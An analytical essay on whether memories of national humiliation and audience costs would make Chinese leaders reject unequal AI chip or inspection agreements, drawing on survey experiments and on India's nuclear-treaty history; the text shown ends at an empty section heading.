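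In the 2014 experiments, backing down raised disapproval by 14 points among people aged 30 or over but by only about 5 among younger people. Li and Chen suggest that the younger group was less critical because patriotic education had worked. If so, the campaign widened the win-set by making it easier for a leader to retreat. In Johnston's Beijing surveys, however, young people were less willing than their elders to support the government when it was wrong. Neither study compared people who had received patriotic education with similar people who had not.

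Li and Chen measured audience costs, since no foreign government dictated terms to China in either story. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down*, came closer to measuring the concession cost. In 2015 they presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested five ways China's leaders could make concessions. The leaders could promise economic sanctions instead of force, appeal to China's "peaceful identity", point to the harm a conflict would do to China's development, accept United Nations mediation, or yield to American military threats.

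The first four raised approval of the leader above the level for making concessions without them. Yielding to American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and people who favoured force. The leader retreated in every case, so the difference came from how he had reached that decision. Quek and Johnston infer that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, American threats may constrain them further. The result suggests that a chip or inspection agreement would be easier to accept through an international body than in exchange for the lifting of an American sanction, even if the text were the same.

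The government's words also affect how the public judges restraint. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China on the government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes, one using an invented crisis and the other reminding people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague threats that the government never carried out. They also approved more when the government justified restraint by promising success later, and when it stressed a shared history of injustice by foreign powers.

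That last finding complicates the decision rule, under which a strong memory can only hurt a leader who accepts unequal terms. These respondents rewarded a government for invoking the memory. A leader might sign a modest AI agreement, recall the Opium War in the same speech, and present the agreement as a way to give Chinese chipmakers more time. But Weiss and Dafoe did not test anything so specific, and approving of a government's record in a dispute differs from approving of a signed concession.

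### Trade as the nearest case to technology

These experiments all concern military matters: invasions, peacekeeping and disputed territory. AI agreements would differ in ways that could make conceding more or less damaging for a leader. Few people have a view on how much computing power a country should be allowed, so the press and the government would have unusual freedom to tell them whether the terms were unequal. But a chip agreement has no neutral mediator as familiar as the United Nations, and the country asking for limits would usually be the United States.

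The trade war of 2018–19 is a better comparison. Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, surveyed over 3,000 Chinese citizens in two waves, in August 2018 and January 2019, and randomly assigned them different hypothetical outcomes of the bargaining with Washington. Yue then estimated how far China's reputation for resolve and the economic consequences each explained their approval of the government. Concern for reputation increased support for standing firm over backing down, and economic losses reduced it.

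In August the economic consideration had at most a fifth as much weight as reputation. By January, after the trade war had fully escalated, it had about half as much, and among people with warmer views of the United States the two weighed almost the same. Yue also analysed more than 500,000 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that the topics moved from resistance towards economic problems and the prospect of a settlement.

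This is the case in the last row of the table, where the terms stay the same but having no deal gets worse. The shortage of computing power that preceded Beijing's change of mind on Nvidia's H200 chip could have worked in a similar way. But tariffs raise prices that ordinary people notice, while a shortage of training chips hurts companies and ministries first. The public may therefore give economic loss less weight in a dispute over chips than Yue's respondents did over tariffs, and a leader would then have less popular support for compromise.

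### What the other government can do

Quek later tested how an opponent can make it easier for a leader to back down, and summarises the results on the University of Hong Kong web page *Professor Kai QUEK*. In "Untying Hands" (2022), he finds that an opponent can make a counterthreat, offer reassurance, or frame the retreat as the right thing to do. In his experiments, all three methods could reduce both the public cost of backing down and the damage that people saw to their country's reputation, so audience costs are partly under the opponent's control.

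The result on counterthreats is hard to reconcile with the finding that American military threats made a Chinese concession less popular. A counterthreat may give a leader who has already made threats a prudent reason to stop, whereas in Quek and Johnston's story the United States was intervening in a dispute between China and Japan. Reassurance looks safer than threats when the public has been taught to recognise foreign coercion.

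Quek and John Koo (2024) tested another method during the trade war. They found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of a retreat by presenting it as a win. But the American government could undo this effect by describing the outcome as an American win in the same terms, even if the United States was the side backing down. The American commerce secretary made this sort of claim with his remark about "addicted" Chinese developers, just after a concession by Washington.

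Chinese officials can also try to reduce how much the memory limits them. Quek and Samuel Chan tested the arguments the government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling and found that they made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt. Highly patriotic citizens were harder to persuade, unless they could clearly see that the government was trying to persuade them. This is evidence against treating the memory as a fixed constraint, at least for a government that wants a deal and is willing to work to win public support for it.

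### Why a leader gains by overstating the anger

Putnam also discusses an advantage of having a small win-set. A negotiator who can truthfully say "my people would never accept that" may get better terms from an opponent who wants an agreement. The opponent cannot observe h, the weight of the memory, so a negotiator can also say this when it is false.

The decision rule shows how much a leader might gain by overstating the weight of the memory, h. Suppose that the true weight is 10 in the first deal in the table. The concession cost is then 4.8, the net value is 5.2, and the leader would accept. If the leader convinces the other side that h is 15, the other side expects a refusal and may offer the more even terms, with d at 0.3. At the true weight, the concession cost of those terms is only 2.4, so the net value rises to 7.6.

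If the other side believes the exaggerated claim and gives up on a deal, the leader gets 4, the value of no deal, instead of 5.2. With these numbers, exaggerating is worthwhile if the chance of better terms is more than one in three. A leader is therefore less tempted to exaggerate when the other side can't make the terms more even, for instance if American law forbids reciprocal inspections.

A leader can easily claim that the public would punish a concession, so the other side has reason to discount the claim. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that street protests can make it more convincing. Anti-foreign protests in an authoritarian state may get out of hand or turn against the government, and suppressing them can also do it harm, so a government takes a real risk by allowing them. Stopping them shows that it wants room to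 compromise.

Weiss compares two crises between China and the United States. The Chinese government allowed mass demonstrations after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, but kept students off the streets after the spy-plane collision in 2001. Eleven days after the collision, it released the American crew in return for a letter expressing regret. Chinese textbooks were much the same in both years, and people had reason to be angry both times, but outsiders saw large protests only in 1999. The size of a protest therefore depends at least as much on what the government wants foreigners to see as on how angry its citizens are.

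Weiss argues that the signal works only because the anger is real enough to be dangerous, and that a government that encourages it may be bound by it. If protests and editorials raised the true h from 10 to 13 in the example above, the original deal's net value would fall to 3.76, and the leader would have to refuse terms that had been acceptable a month earlier. The Global Times editors could have been bluffing when they wrote the headline comparing the trade talks to 1840, but the headline could still have limited the terms the government could accept once millions had read it.

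### How foreigners read Chinese anger

The tactic also fails if foreigners don't believe it. The Asia Society report describes a 2022 experiment, part of political scientist Andrew Chubb's research on this question, with about a thousand people in each of 11 countries and territories around China. Respondents first read about a crisis between their own country and China that the two governments were handling in secret. They estimated how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down, and said what their own government should do. They answered again after learning that Beijing had made the crisis public through an official threat, a wave of online calls for war or street protests.

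After the news, 43 per cent of respondents raised their overall estimate of China's resolve and 39 per cent lowered it. More people lowered than raised their estimate of China's willingness to use force, though Chinese public anger tended to persuade them that Beijing would impose economic punishment and would not back down. Street protests were generally a credible sign that China would hold its position, as Weiss's theory predicts, but Vietnamese respondents tended to see online anger as a bluff.

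When asked what their own government should do, 60 to 65 per cent of respondents did not change their answers. Nearly 20 per cent became more favourable to sending military reinforcements and 17 per cent became less favourable, a small difference. Asia Society still interprets the overall pattern as provocation more than deterrence, and cites South Korea, where a Chinese boycott over an American missile-defence system strengthened the government's commitment to installing it.

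Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, put a similar scenario to 799 international-affairs experts in nine countries. The experts took Chinese public anger much more seriously than ordinary citizens had. It consistently raised their estimates of the chance that China would use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down, but it also made them more inclined to favour a military response and to stand firm. A Chinese negotiator who invokes public anger may therefore persuade American officials that China is constrained but also make them less willing to compromise.

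Dislike of China has a similar effect. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the 2022 survey, found that people with more negative feelings towards China also thought it more resolved. The people most likely to believe that Beijing cannot give way may therefore be the least interested in helping it do so. These studies, too, concern clashes at sea and on land borders, and their respondents were not asked to trade anything for China's cooperation, as parties to an AI agreement would be.

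### Whether real leaders pay

People who express disapproval in a survey may never act on it. Li and Chen asked those who disapproved in their first experiment how they would show it. Just over half said they would forward critical posts online, almost a quarter said they would write their own, and about as many said they would do nothing. China's censors can remove such posts, but officials also read them as a warning of unrest.

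Historians and political scientists who study real crises are more sceptical of audience costs than the experimenters are. Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for leaders who had gained leverage from audience costs or suffered them, and found hardly any. Their cases included Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the hostage crisis in Iran. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to leave themselves no way out, and publics cared more about the policy than about whether it matched earlier words. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and likewise found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them.

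These doubts weaken the case for audience costs more than the case for concession costs. Snyder and Borghard argue that people care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat, and that most of the audience costs they did find arose where the public already wanted a hard line. A Chinese public that expected defiance because of the Opium War would be such a case. But Snyder and Borghard also show how leaders can avoid the cost of backing down. A leader can defer to a neutral party, claim that the other side conceded something elsewhere, or insist that the case is unique and sets no precedent. Each excuse makes a retreat look less like submission, and Chinese officials could use any of them to defend an AI agreement.

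Concession costs are also hard to observe in real cases, because a leader who expects them will avoid the deal. Kenneth Schultz, another political scientist, made this point about audience costs: sensible leaders don't make threats that they might have to abandon at high cost, so the highest costs never appear in the record. Similarly, the terms that would most offend the Chinese public may be ones that Beijing rejects in private or that nobody proposes. The Asia Society report therefore urges foreign researchers to ask their Chinese counterparts for examples of concessions that public opinion stopped Xi from making, and for evidence that he wanted to make them.

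## How leaders themselves read unequal offers

A secret negotiation protects leaders from public anger, but they may still refuse an offer they see as an attempt to dominate their country. In April 1990 Deng Xiaoping told a Thai businessman how he had reacted when the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed to impose sanctions on China after the Tiananmen crackdown. China Daily's *We are working to revitalize the Chinese nation* (1990) quotes him as saying "my immediate association was to 1900", the year that troops from eight powers invaded China. Deng noted that every G7 country except Canada had been among the eight, along with Russia and Austria.

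Deng made the comparison almost a year before Jiang Zemin's letter to the education minister, so the patriotic education campaign cannot have given him the idea. In March 2021, after Western governments imposed sanctions over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said their actions reminded people of the eight powers. She added that China was "no longer what it was 120 years ago" (Taipei Times, 2021). Hua was speaking publicly for the government, while Deng claimed to be describing a private reaction. His talk was later published in his selected works, however.

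### Reasoning by analogy

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied comparisons of this kind in *Analogies at War* (1992), a book about the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. Khong argued that leaders use a past event to work out what sort of situation they face, what is at stake and what to do, and then to judge each option's chance of success, its morality and its dangers. American officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea, for example, thought intervention could succeed but worried that it might draw China into the war.

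If Washington proposed international inspections to count the chips in Chinese data centres, a Chinese official might first be reminded of the years when foreigners ran China's customs service and had its trade figures. The official might then conclude that the Americans, like the treaty powers, want privileges they can enlarge. After that, even the safeguards would look like traps. A clause that reopens the terms after two years would seem like an opportunity for further demands, because harsher agreements followed the Treaty of Nanjing. An exemption for civilian machines would require China to reveal which machines were military. The same reasoning can make American warnings about dangerous AI sound like a pretext.

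An analogy can therefore lead a leader to refuse a deal even without any concession cost, by lowering V, the deal's value to the leader. In another invented example, a deal is worth 10 if Washington keeps its word and 0 if Washington uses it against China, while no deal is worth 4. A leader who puts the chance of good faith at 80 per cent values the deal at 8 and accepts. A leader who has 1900 in mind and puts the chance at 30 per cent values the deal at 3 and refuses, even if the terms are equal and the public never hears of them. More equal terms would make this leader more likely to accept only if they also made Washington seem more likely to keep its word.

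The same past can also suggest different lessons. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, describes how members of the Bush administration drew on Vietnam in 2001. President Bush worried about losing public support, Colin Powell about fighting without a coherent plan, and Donald Rumsfeld about pausing the bombing. Mumford cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who holds that leaders tend to draw analogies from events they lived through, events that marked their generation, or the last war. Mumford adds events that are notorious across generations. In China, the century of humiliation is one of these. But Mumford thinks that since 2001 leaders have increasingly used analogies to justify policies they already favoured, so an official's comparison is poor evidence that it shaped the decision.

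### Miller's post-imperial ideology

Manjari Chatterjee Miller argues in *Wronged by Empire* (2013) that colonialism was a collective trauma that left countries such as India and China with a "post-imperial ideology" that shapes their foreign policy. Their main goal is to have other states recognise them as victims, which leads them to seek as much territorial sovereignty and status as they can. Miller expects the ideology to matter most when a government sees a threat to its sovereignty or prestige, or to borders it regards as non-negotiable. In an AI agreement, foreign inspections could threaten sovereignty, and a ceiling that preserved an American lead could threaten prestige.

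Miller compared the words in 2,545 speeches from the United Nations General Debate between 1993 and 2007 to find out whether former colonies still present themselves as victims. Any two groups of countries will differ somewhat in vocabulary, so she also split the countries at random in 200 other ways for comparison. Pardesi (2014), in *Miller, Wronged by Empire*, criticises much of Miller's book but accepts that the difference between colonised and non-colonised states was statistically significant and that the former colonies' speeches expressed a strong sense of victimisation. However, these are public speeches to other governments, and a government that wants aid or votes has reason to recall its suffering.

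Miller's case studies deal more directly with actual decisions. In 1960 India and China failed to settle their border, and two years later they fought over it. Drawing on letters between the two countries' leaders, Miller argues that each government saw itself as the victim and the other as the aggressor, so neither would give up land. She thinks security concerns cannot explain why India pushed troops forward with a weaker army, why China offered to drop its claims in the east if India dropped its claims in the west, or why China withdrew after winning the war. She argues that China did not regard its offer as a concession, because it considered the western area its own, and that it withdrew to avoid looking like an aggressor.

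Pardesi finds a military reason for each of these choices. India was responding to a Chinese advance, and China needed the western area for its only all-weather road to Tibet. The eastern area mattered much less for controlling Tibet, and China would have struggled to supply troops south of the Himalayas while the United States was starting to arm India. The case therefore doesn't show that memory overrode security, although both governments may have felt as wronged as Miller says.

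Miller's account of Japan's bid for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council in 2004–05 is more persuasive. She argues that China opposed it because a seat would have recognised Japan as a responsible power before it had come to terms with its imperial past. China supported Germany's and India's bids. The Asan Forum's *Wronged by Empire* objects that India was far weaker than Japan and so less of a threat, but Pardesi finds Miller's explanation plausible here. If Miller is right, Chinese leaders may judge an AI proposal partly by who makes it, and the same limits might be easier to accept from Brazil than from Japan. On Miller's other case, India's 1998 nuclear tests, Pardesi thinks resentment of an unequal nuclear order might explain the timing but not the decision to build weapons.

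Pardesi's more basic objection is that Miller's theory is partly circular. Miller makes the pursuit of sovereignty and status part of the ideology, then looks for the ideology's influence where sovereignty and status are at stake. Most governments would be stubborn in those situations, whatever their history. India also has no equivalent of China's "century of humiliation" narrative, although India was formally a colony and China never was. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh even spoke in Britain about the benefits of colonialism. Miller's theory starts from what happened, but the difference makes sense if the memory also depends on who teaches it.

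### How states behave after a humiliation

The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart studies humiliation in all states, not only former colonies. She defines it as the emotional response to a loss of status that people think undeserved. In *Status Competition and Territorial Aggression* (2014), she argues that states are more likely to assert their status, even through acts of little material value, after others have questioned it. Her evidence comes from the European scramble for African colonies. France annexed Tunis in 1881, ten years after its defeat by Prussia. After Britain intervened alone in Egypt in 1882, France also acquired part of the Congo.

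*Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), Barnhart's study of territorial changes between 1816 and 2000, found that great powers that had lost territory against their will were more likely to try to seize some later. They usually took it from weaker third countries and only rarely sought direct revenge. Barnhart's later book, discussed by Rathbun, Larson and colleagues in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-48* (2022), used data on international disputes and found that states that had suffered a military defeat were 42 per cent more likely than others to start a conflict, from a threat to a war, in the next ten years. In the book's survey experiments, Americans who read about their country's failures, or about foreigners' disrespect for its rights, supported more aggressive policies than those who had not. Anger accounted for more of this effect than humiliation did.

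Barnhart also expects humiliated states to seek symbols of high status, such as nuclear weapons and space programmes, and she considers post-war treaties that impose lasting restrictions especially humiliating. Advanced AI could be such a symbol today, so a leader who felt humiliated might value it for more than its military and commercial uses. But Barnhart finds that humiliated states are cautious and often wait to act until they are stronger. A government might therefore sign an unequal AI agreement while it was behind and abandon it after catching up.

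Barnhart's reviewers doubt that her data isolate the effect of humiliation. Michael Masterson points out that defeat also changes a country's economy, politics and military doctrine, any of which could lead to later conflict. Joseph Parent complains that almost any act of self-assertion over several decades could count as a consequence of humiliation. Applying the results to China requires a further step, because Barnhart measured what states did in the decades after a defeat, while China's leaders would be responding to defeats that ended some eighty years ago.

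### Humiliation and the price of refusing

Masterson (2020), in *National Humiliation and International Conflict*, tried to separate the emotion of humiliation from the events that cause it. In 2018 he asked 804 Americans to write about a time they had felt humiliated, a time they had felt ashamed, or their last trip to the grocery store. They then read about a country that had invaded its neighbour and said whether the United States should send troops. Some read that intervention would be very costly and others that it would not, and some also read that American status was at stake.

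Feeling humiliated increased support for intervention, while feeling ashamed did not. Nearly all of the increase came from people who had read that intervention would be very costly, and it was almost as large as the drop in support that the high cost caused across the whole sample. Mentioning status made no detectable difference. Masterson concludes that humiliation works by making people less sensitive to costs.

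Masterson tested this again with 196 people playing a game for real money. Two players took turns choosing whether to attack or keep the peace, and peace paid each of them $6. A player who attacked a peaceful opponent earned $7 when war was cheap but only $5 when it was expensive, so two players who cared only about money would keep the peace when war was expensive. Humiliation made players more likely to attack when war was expensive, but by a few percentage points at most. In *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences*, Masterson (2022) infers that humiliation narrows the range of settlements both sides would prefer to fighting.

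If this carries over to technology, a humiliated leader would give too little weight to the consequences of refusing an offer, such as a shortage of chips or an unchecked race to build dangerous systems. But Masterson's subjects were Americans recalling personal humiliations and deciding whether to fight, a very different situation from Chinese officials deciding whether to sign an agreement. He tried to repeat the study in China but could not, because questions about hypothetical international crises had become too sensitive. His analysis of more than 1.6 billion posts on the Chinese social media site Weibo from 2009 to 2014 addresses national humiliation more directly. Posts that invoked it were more likely to support military force, territorial claims and trade barriers.

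On leaders, Masterson relies on a 2014 study by LeVeck and colleagues, in which elites were even more likely than the general public to reject unfavourable offers that were still better than no deal. This is the most direct evidence that experienced decision-makers will accept a worse outcome rather than agree to unequal terms. It also suggests that they may do so simply because the terms are unfair, even without any memory of foreign coercion.

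### Whether officials believe the story they teach

Zheng Wang claims that the memory of national humiliation guides Chinese foreign policy as well as public opinion. In a review that shares the title of Wang's book, *Never Forget National Humiliation*, the retired ambassador Joe Rogers accepts Wang's account of the propaganda but rejects his claim about foreign policy. Rogers argues that once Wang has shown that the Party's propagandists constructed the story, the idea that it directs those same people in foreign policy is "simply not credible".

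The history of the campaign supports Rogers. The officials who launched it had lived for decades with the victor narrative. They replaced it soon after a political crisis, for reasons they wrote down, and chose which events to leave out. They also allowed angry crowds outside the American embassy in 1999 but kept students off the streets in 2001, which suggests that they could set the grievance aside. Fredman (2012), in the otherwise admiring review *Chinese Exceptionalism*, thinks Wang proves only for those two crises that the memory dominates official procedure. Parent argues that politicians everywhere have reason to call something a humiliation, whether or not they feel it, because doing so justifies an extreme response.

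One weakness in this objection is that the Party revived an older story instead of inventing one. People can also believe a story they spread for advantage. Jiang Zemin was ten when Japan began its full-scale invasion in 1937, so he did not need to learn about it from a textbook. A leader can also know that an account is selective and still believe that foreign powers want to keep China weak.

The reply that later officials learned the story at school does not yet apply to the top leaders. Someone who entered high school in 1992, when the new textbooks arrived, is now about 50. Xi Jinping was already 39 that year and had grown up with the victor narrative. The reply fits the officials who draft briefings on chips and negotiate technical clauses better than it fits the leaders who approve them. Rogers himself describes people taught this story. His MBA students at a leading Chinese university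 were eager for war with Japan and had never considered that China might lose. They may not be typical, since young Beijingers in Johnston's surveys were less nationalistic than their elders.

Masterson's reply does cover top leaders. He argues that audiences can often tell when a speaker is pretending, so a party that relies on appeals to national humiliation will tend to promote people who really feel it. He adds that leaders who perform the emotion often enough may come to feel it. This is a theory, not a finding, and it fits elected politicians better than Chinese officials, who rise by satisfying their superiors. Those superiors may reward a convincing display of loyalty without caring whether it is sincere.

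### Telling belief from performance

Private records are the most obvious evidence of how leaders read unequal offers. Masterson reasons that leaders who use humiliation only as a tactic will talk about it in public but not among themselves. His best example is an account of a closed meeting after the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing, at which China's top leaders speculated that the Americans had done it deliberately to humiliate China. The account, published in 2002 under the pen name Zong Hairen, is hard for outsiders to check. Leaders may also perform for one another, since nobody at such a meeting wants to be seen excusing the Americans. Even a confidential letter may be written to persuade. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister Anthony Eden compared Egypt's leader to Hitler in a letter to President Eisenhower, hoping to win American support for military action.

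Better evidence would be a refusal that the government meant to keep secret and that left it worse off. If Beijing turned down a confidential offer of advanced chips in return for modest inspections, fear of its citizens' reaction could not explain the decision. Security concerns still might, as they did for each of Miller's puzzles about the 1962 war. The strongest evidence would be Chinese leaders rejecting an offer that their military and economic advisers favoured.

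Officials who believe the story should also apply it when it is inconvenient. Russia was one of the eight powers that invaded in 1900, as Deng recalled, and is now a close partner of Beijing. Germany was another, yet China supported its bid for a Security Council seat. Miller could answer that Germany, unlike Japan, has faced up to its past. But Chinese officials seem to recall the eight powers mainly when Western governments impose sanctions, which suggests that present disputes determine when they bring up the history. The memory may still make them more suspicious once they do.

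A foreign government could get some idea of whether leaders distrust it or worry only about their public by making the same offer twice, first in confidence and then, if that failed, through a country that took no part in the old invasions. Leaders worried only about their public would probably be more flexible in confidence, while those who distrusted the proposer would probably become more flexible only when the offer came from the other country.

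## India and unequal nuclear rules

Outsiders have very few private records of how Chinese leaders judged unequal offers, but they have some for Indian leaders. India refused to sign the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and historians can now read formerly secret papers in which its officials discussed the refusal. Forty years later, India gained access to civil nuclear trade without signing. Its prime minister had to win a vote in Parliament to secure this access, so the political risk of a concession is easier to see than in China.

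### A treaty with two classes of state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT; text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that met this definition were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country that joins must promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in its peaceful facilities under a system of inspections and records called safeguards.

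The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. They also promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not require them to accept inspectors. A country that first tests a bomb after the cut-off could gain the same status only through an amendment, which needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

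India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only as a country without nuclear weapons, while China, which had defeated India in their 1962 border war, could keep its bombs.

### What Indian officials wrote in secret

In April 1968 Azim Husain, India's disarmament negotiator, reviewed India's public objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for his own government and found several of them weak. India had objected that the treaty did not stop the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no firm link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work, and imposed inspections only on countries without the bomb. In *NPT and Security Assurances*, Husain (1968) called the complaint about the existing powers' stockpiles "purely tactical", since most countries accepted that this treaty dealt only with the spread of weapons to new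 countries. He advised mentioning one-sided inspections, the objection closest to a memory of foreign control, only lightly, because pressing the point would embarrass the Soviet Union.

Husain also wanted India to be careful how much it said about the Chinese threat. If China seemed the main reason for refusing, the great powers might remove that reason by offering better security guarantees, and frightened Indians might demand a bomb.

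Nine days later P. N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, drafted *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968). He told India's delegates to vote for improvements to the treaty and then explain that the changes did not go far enough, adding that "it is safe to predict that they will not". Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, concludes from these papers that the government had decided to refuse the treaty before the joint American and Soviet draft was ready, and that it used idealism to cover national interest. When the General Assembly approved the treaty that June, India abstained instead of voting against it.

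Neither of the Indian papers mentions British rule, which, by Masterson's test of what leaders say in private, supports the view that the grievance was a tool. But both papers were mainly about how to present a decision already taken, so they are weaker evidence of why India took it. Haksar's draft does open with a comparison to the peace treaty with Japan, which India had refused to sign because it was "unequal and discriminatory". He gave the refusal as an example of judging events by India's own interests, so he seems to have counted equal treatment among them.

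### "Nuclear apartheid"

The best-known statement of the grievance came thirty years later, after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), published in the American journal Foreign Affairs. He argued that most countries either had nuclear weapons or were protected by an ally that did, while Africa and southern Asia had neither. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". Husain had used a similar phrase in public within the year before his secret note, when he described an American offer to sell peaceful nuclear explosions to other countries as "atomic apartheid".

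Singh's case was mostly about security. He argued that China had helped Pakistan with nuclear technology and had faced no penalty under the treaty. If deterrence worked for Western countries, he saw no reason it would not work for India. He claimed that India could have gone on without openly building weapons if the treaty's 1995 extension had not permanently legitimized the five countries' arsenals.

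Singh also offered to have India stop testing, promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and join talks on ending the production of material for bombs. A nuclear power might make such commitments, and Singh insisted that India now was one. He still called for every country to disarm, but in the meantime his main complaint was that the rules did not recognize India as a nuclear power.

The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a "widespread public thirst for international recognition". On this account, resentment over status and fear of China both gave India reason to test, so the decision alone cannot show how much each mattered.

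### Denials that became a national story

Indians have a more practical grievance about technology denial, in which supplier countries jointly refuse to sell a technology to a particular country. The grievance dates from India's 1974 nuclear test. Goswami explains in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that India made the device with plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. India then had to develop its own methods for enriching uranium, making heavy water and building reactors, which took decades and a great deal of money.

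When India sought an American supercomputer to predict the weather, Washington refused one model but approved the sale of a smaller one. *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* (Los Angeles Times, October 1987) reported that India had settled for a single-processor Cray instead of the two-processor version it wanted. The next month a minister told Parliament that the smaller machine "meets India's needs", according to *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The Cray went into service at the national weather centre in March 1989. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), a presentation from the state's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), gives a simpler account, in which the sale was "denied" and India therefore set up C-DAC, which delivered the PARAM 8000 supercomputer in July 1991.

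A second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, fits the popular story better. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) reported that Cray built the $10 million machine but never delivered it. American officials argued for two years over how to ensure India would not use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. By then C-DAC had linked up to 256 small, ordinary computers into a PARAM that was 28 times more powerful than the undelivered Cray, though far behind Cray's best. A basic PARAM cost $350,000.

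The conditions on the Cray that India did receive are the closest parallel to proposals for monitoring AI chips. In 1992, Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness" after engineers working on a combat aircraft and missiles could not use the weather centre's computer. The safeguard worked as Washington intended, but it also created a new grievance. Auerbach reported that a Cray official thought the company's machines were better than Indian ones, but not by enough to overcome India's anger at losing control over how it used them.

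The third denial concerned rocket engines that burn extremely cold liquid fuel and can lift heavy satellites. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two engine stages and the technology to make more. The United States said the transfer broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles, and imposed sanctions on both agencies in May 1992. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) reports that Washington offered Russia access to the satellite-launch market and a role in the space station, worth far more than the contract, if it dropped the deal.

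Russia gave way to American pressure in July 1993. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that Moscow would still sell India finished engines but would transfer no more technology. The speaker of the Russian parliament warned that scrapping the contract would be a "national disgrace", so Russians as well as Indians could see the pressure as humiliating.

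ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, still tells this story. In a June 2026 lecture, he thanked "the countries that denied the technology" and said India had since developed three cryogenic systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India mastered cryogenic engine technology once denied to it*. But the agency bought several finished stages from Russia for its early flights, according to ISRO's website. The Week's columnist also blames ISRO for ignoring a colleague who had warned that the deal would bring sanctions and that the failing Soviet Union would not withstand American pressure.

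In these examples, scientific agencies with programmes and budgets to defend keep the memory alive. They tell it as a triumph in which foreigners refused to share technology and India built it itself. That could encourage a government to refuse foreign technology that comes with conditions, but Indian analysts also draw the opposite lesson. Sharma and Prasad, in *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans*, argue that past denials should teach India to collaborate more with other countries while it still can, and to use that collaboration to build its own strengths.

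### The civil nuclear deal of 2005–08

By 2005 India had nuclear weapons, but its power stations were short of uranium and most suppliers would not sell it any. In July that year Prime Minister Manmohan Singh and President George W. Bush agreed on the outline of a deal. Bush promised that he would ask Congress to change American law and would persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception for India. In return, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection.

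The arrangement then depended on who decided which facilities were civilian, and the separation plan that Singh presented to Parliament in March 2006 left that choice with India. Rediff's *Strategic nuclear programme to continue* (2006) quotes him as saying that the government kept "the sole right" to classify future reactors. Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* reports how much stayed outside inspection. Chari, an Indian analyst, describes the assurances India received in exchange for making the inspections permanent.

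| Issue | What India accepted | What India protected |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors built or under construction | Inspectors at 14 of 22, phased in by 2014 | Eight reactors with no inspectors |
| Future reactors | Inspection of all civilian ones | The right to decide which are civilian |
| Fuel already used | Nothing | A stock with plutonium for more than 1,000 weapons |
| Duration | Permanent inspection of the chosen reactors | Help with fuel supplies, and "corrective measures" if they failed |
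| The treaty | Wider access for IAEA inspectors at civilian sites | No signature |

Six of the 14 reactors were already due for inspection, so the deal added eight. Singh also agreed to shut down CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that had made the plutonium for the 1974 test. He assured Parliament that there would be "no capping of our strategic program". Chari concluded that India had secured its interests without conceding much.

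The earlier decision rule helps to explain why this design worked. Singh read the terms out in Parliament, so the chance that the public would see them (p) was close to 1, and he could do little about the weight of the memory (h). But letting India draw up the list made the terms look less unequal (d). Uranium shortages also made going without a deal less attractive. The terms were still not equal, because the five recognised powers had accepted no comparable permanent inspections. But India would admit inspectors to places it had chosen, while a country that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear activities.

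### The confidence vote

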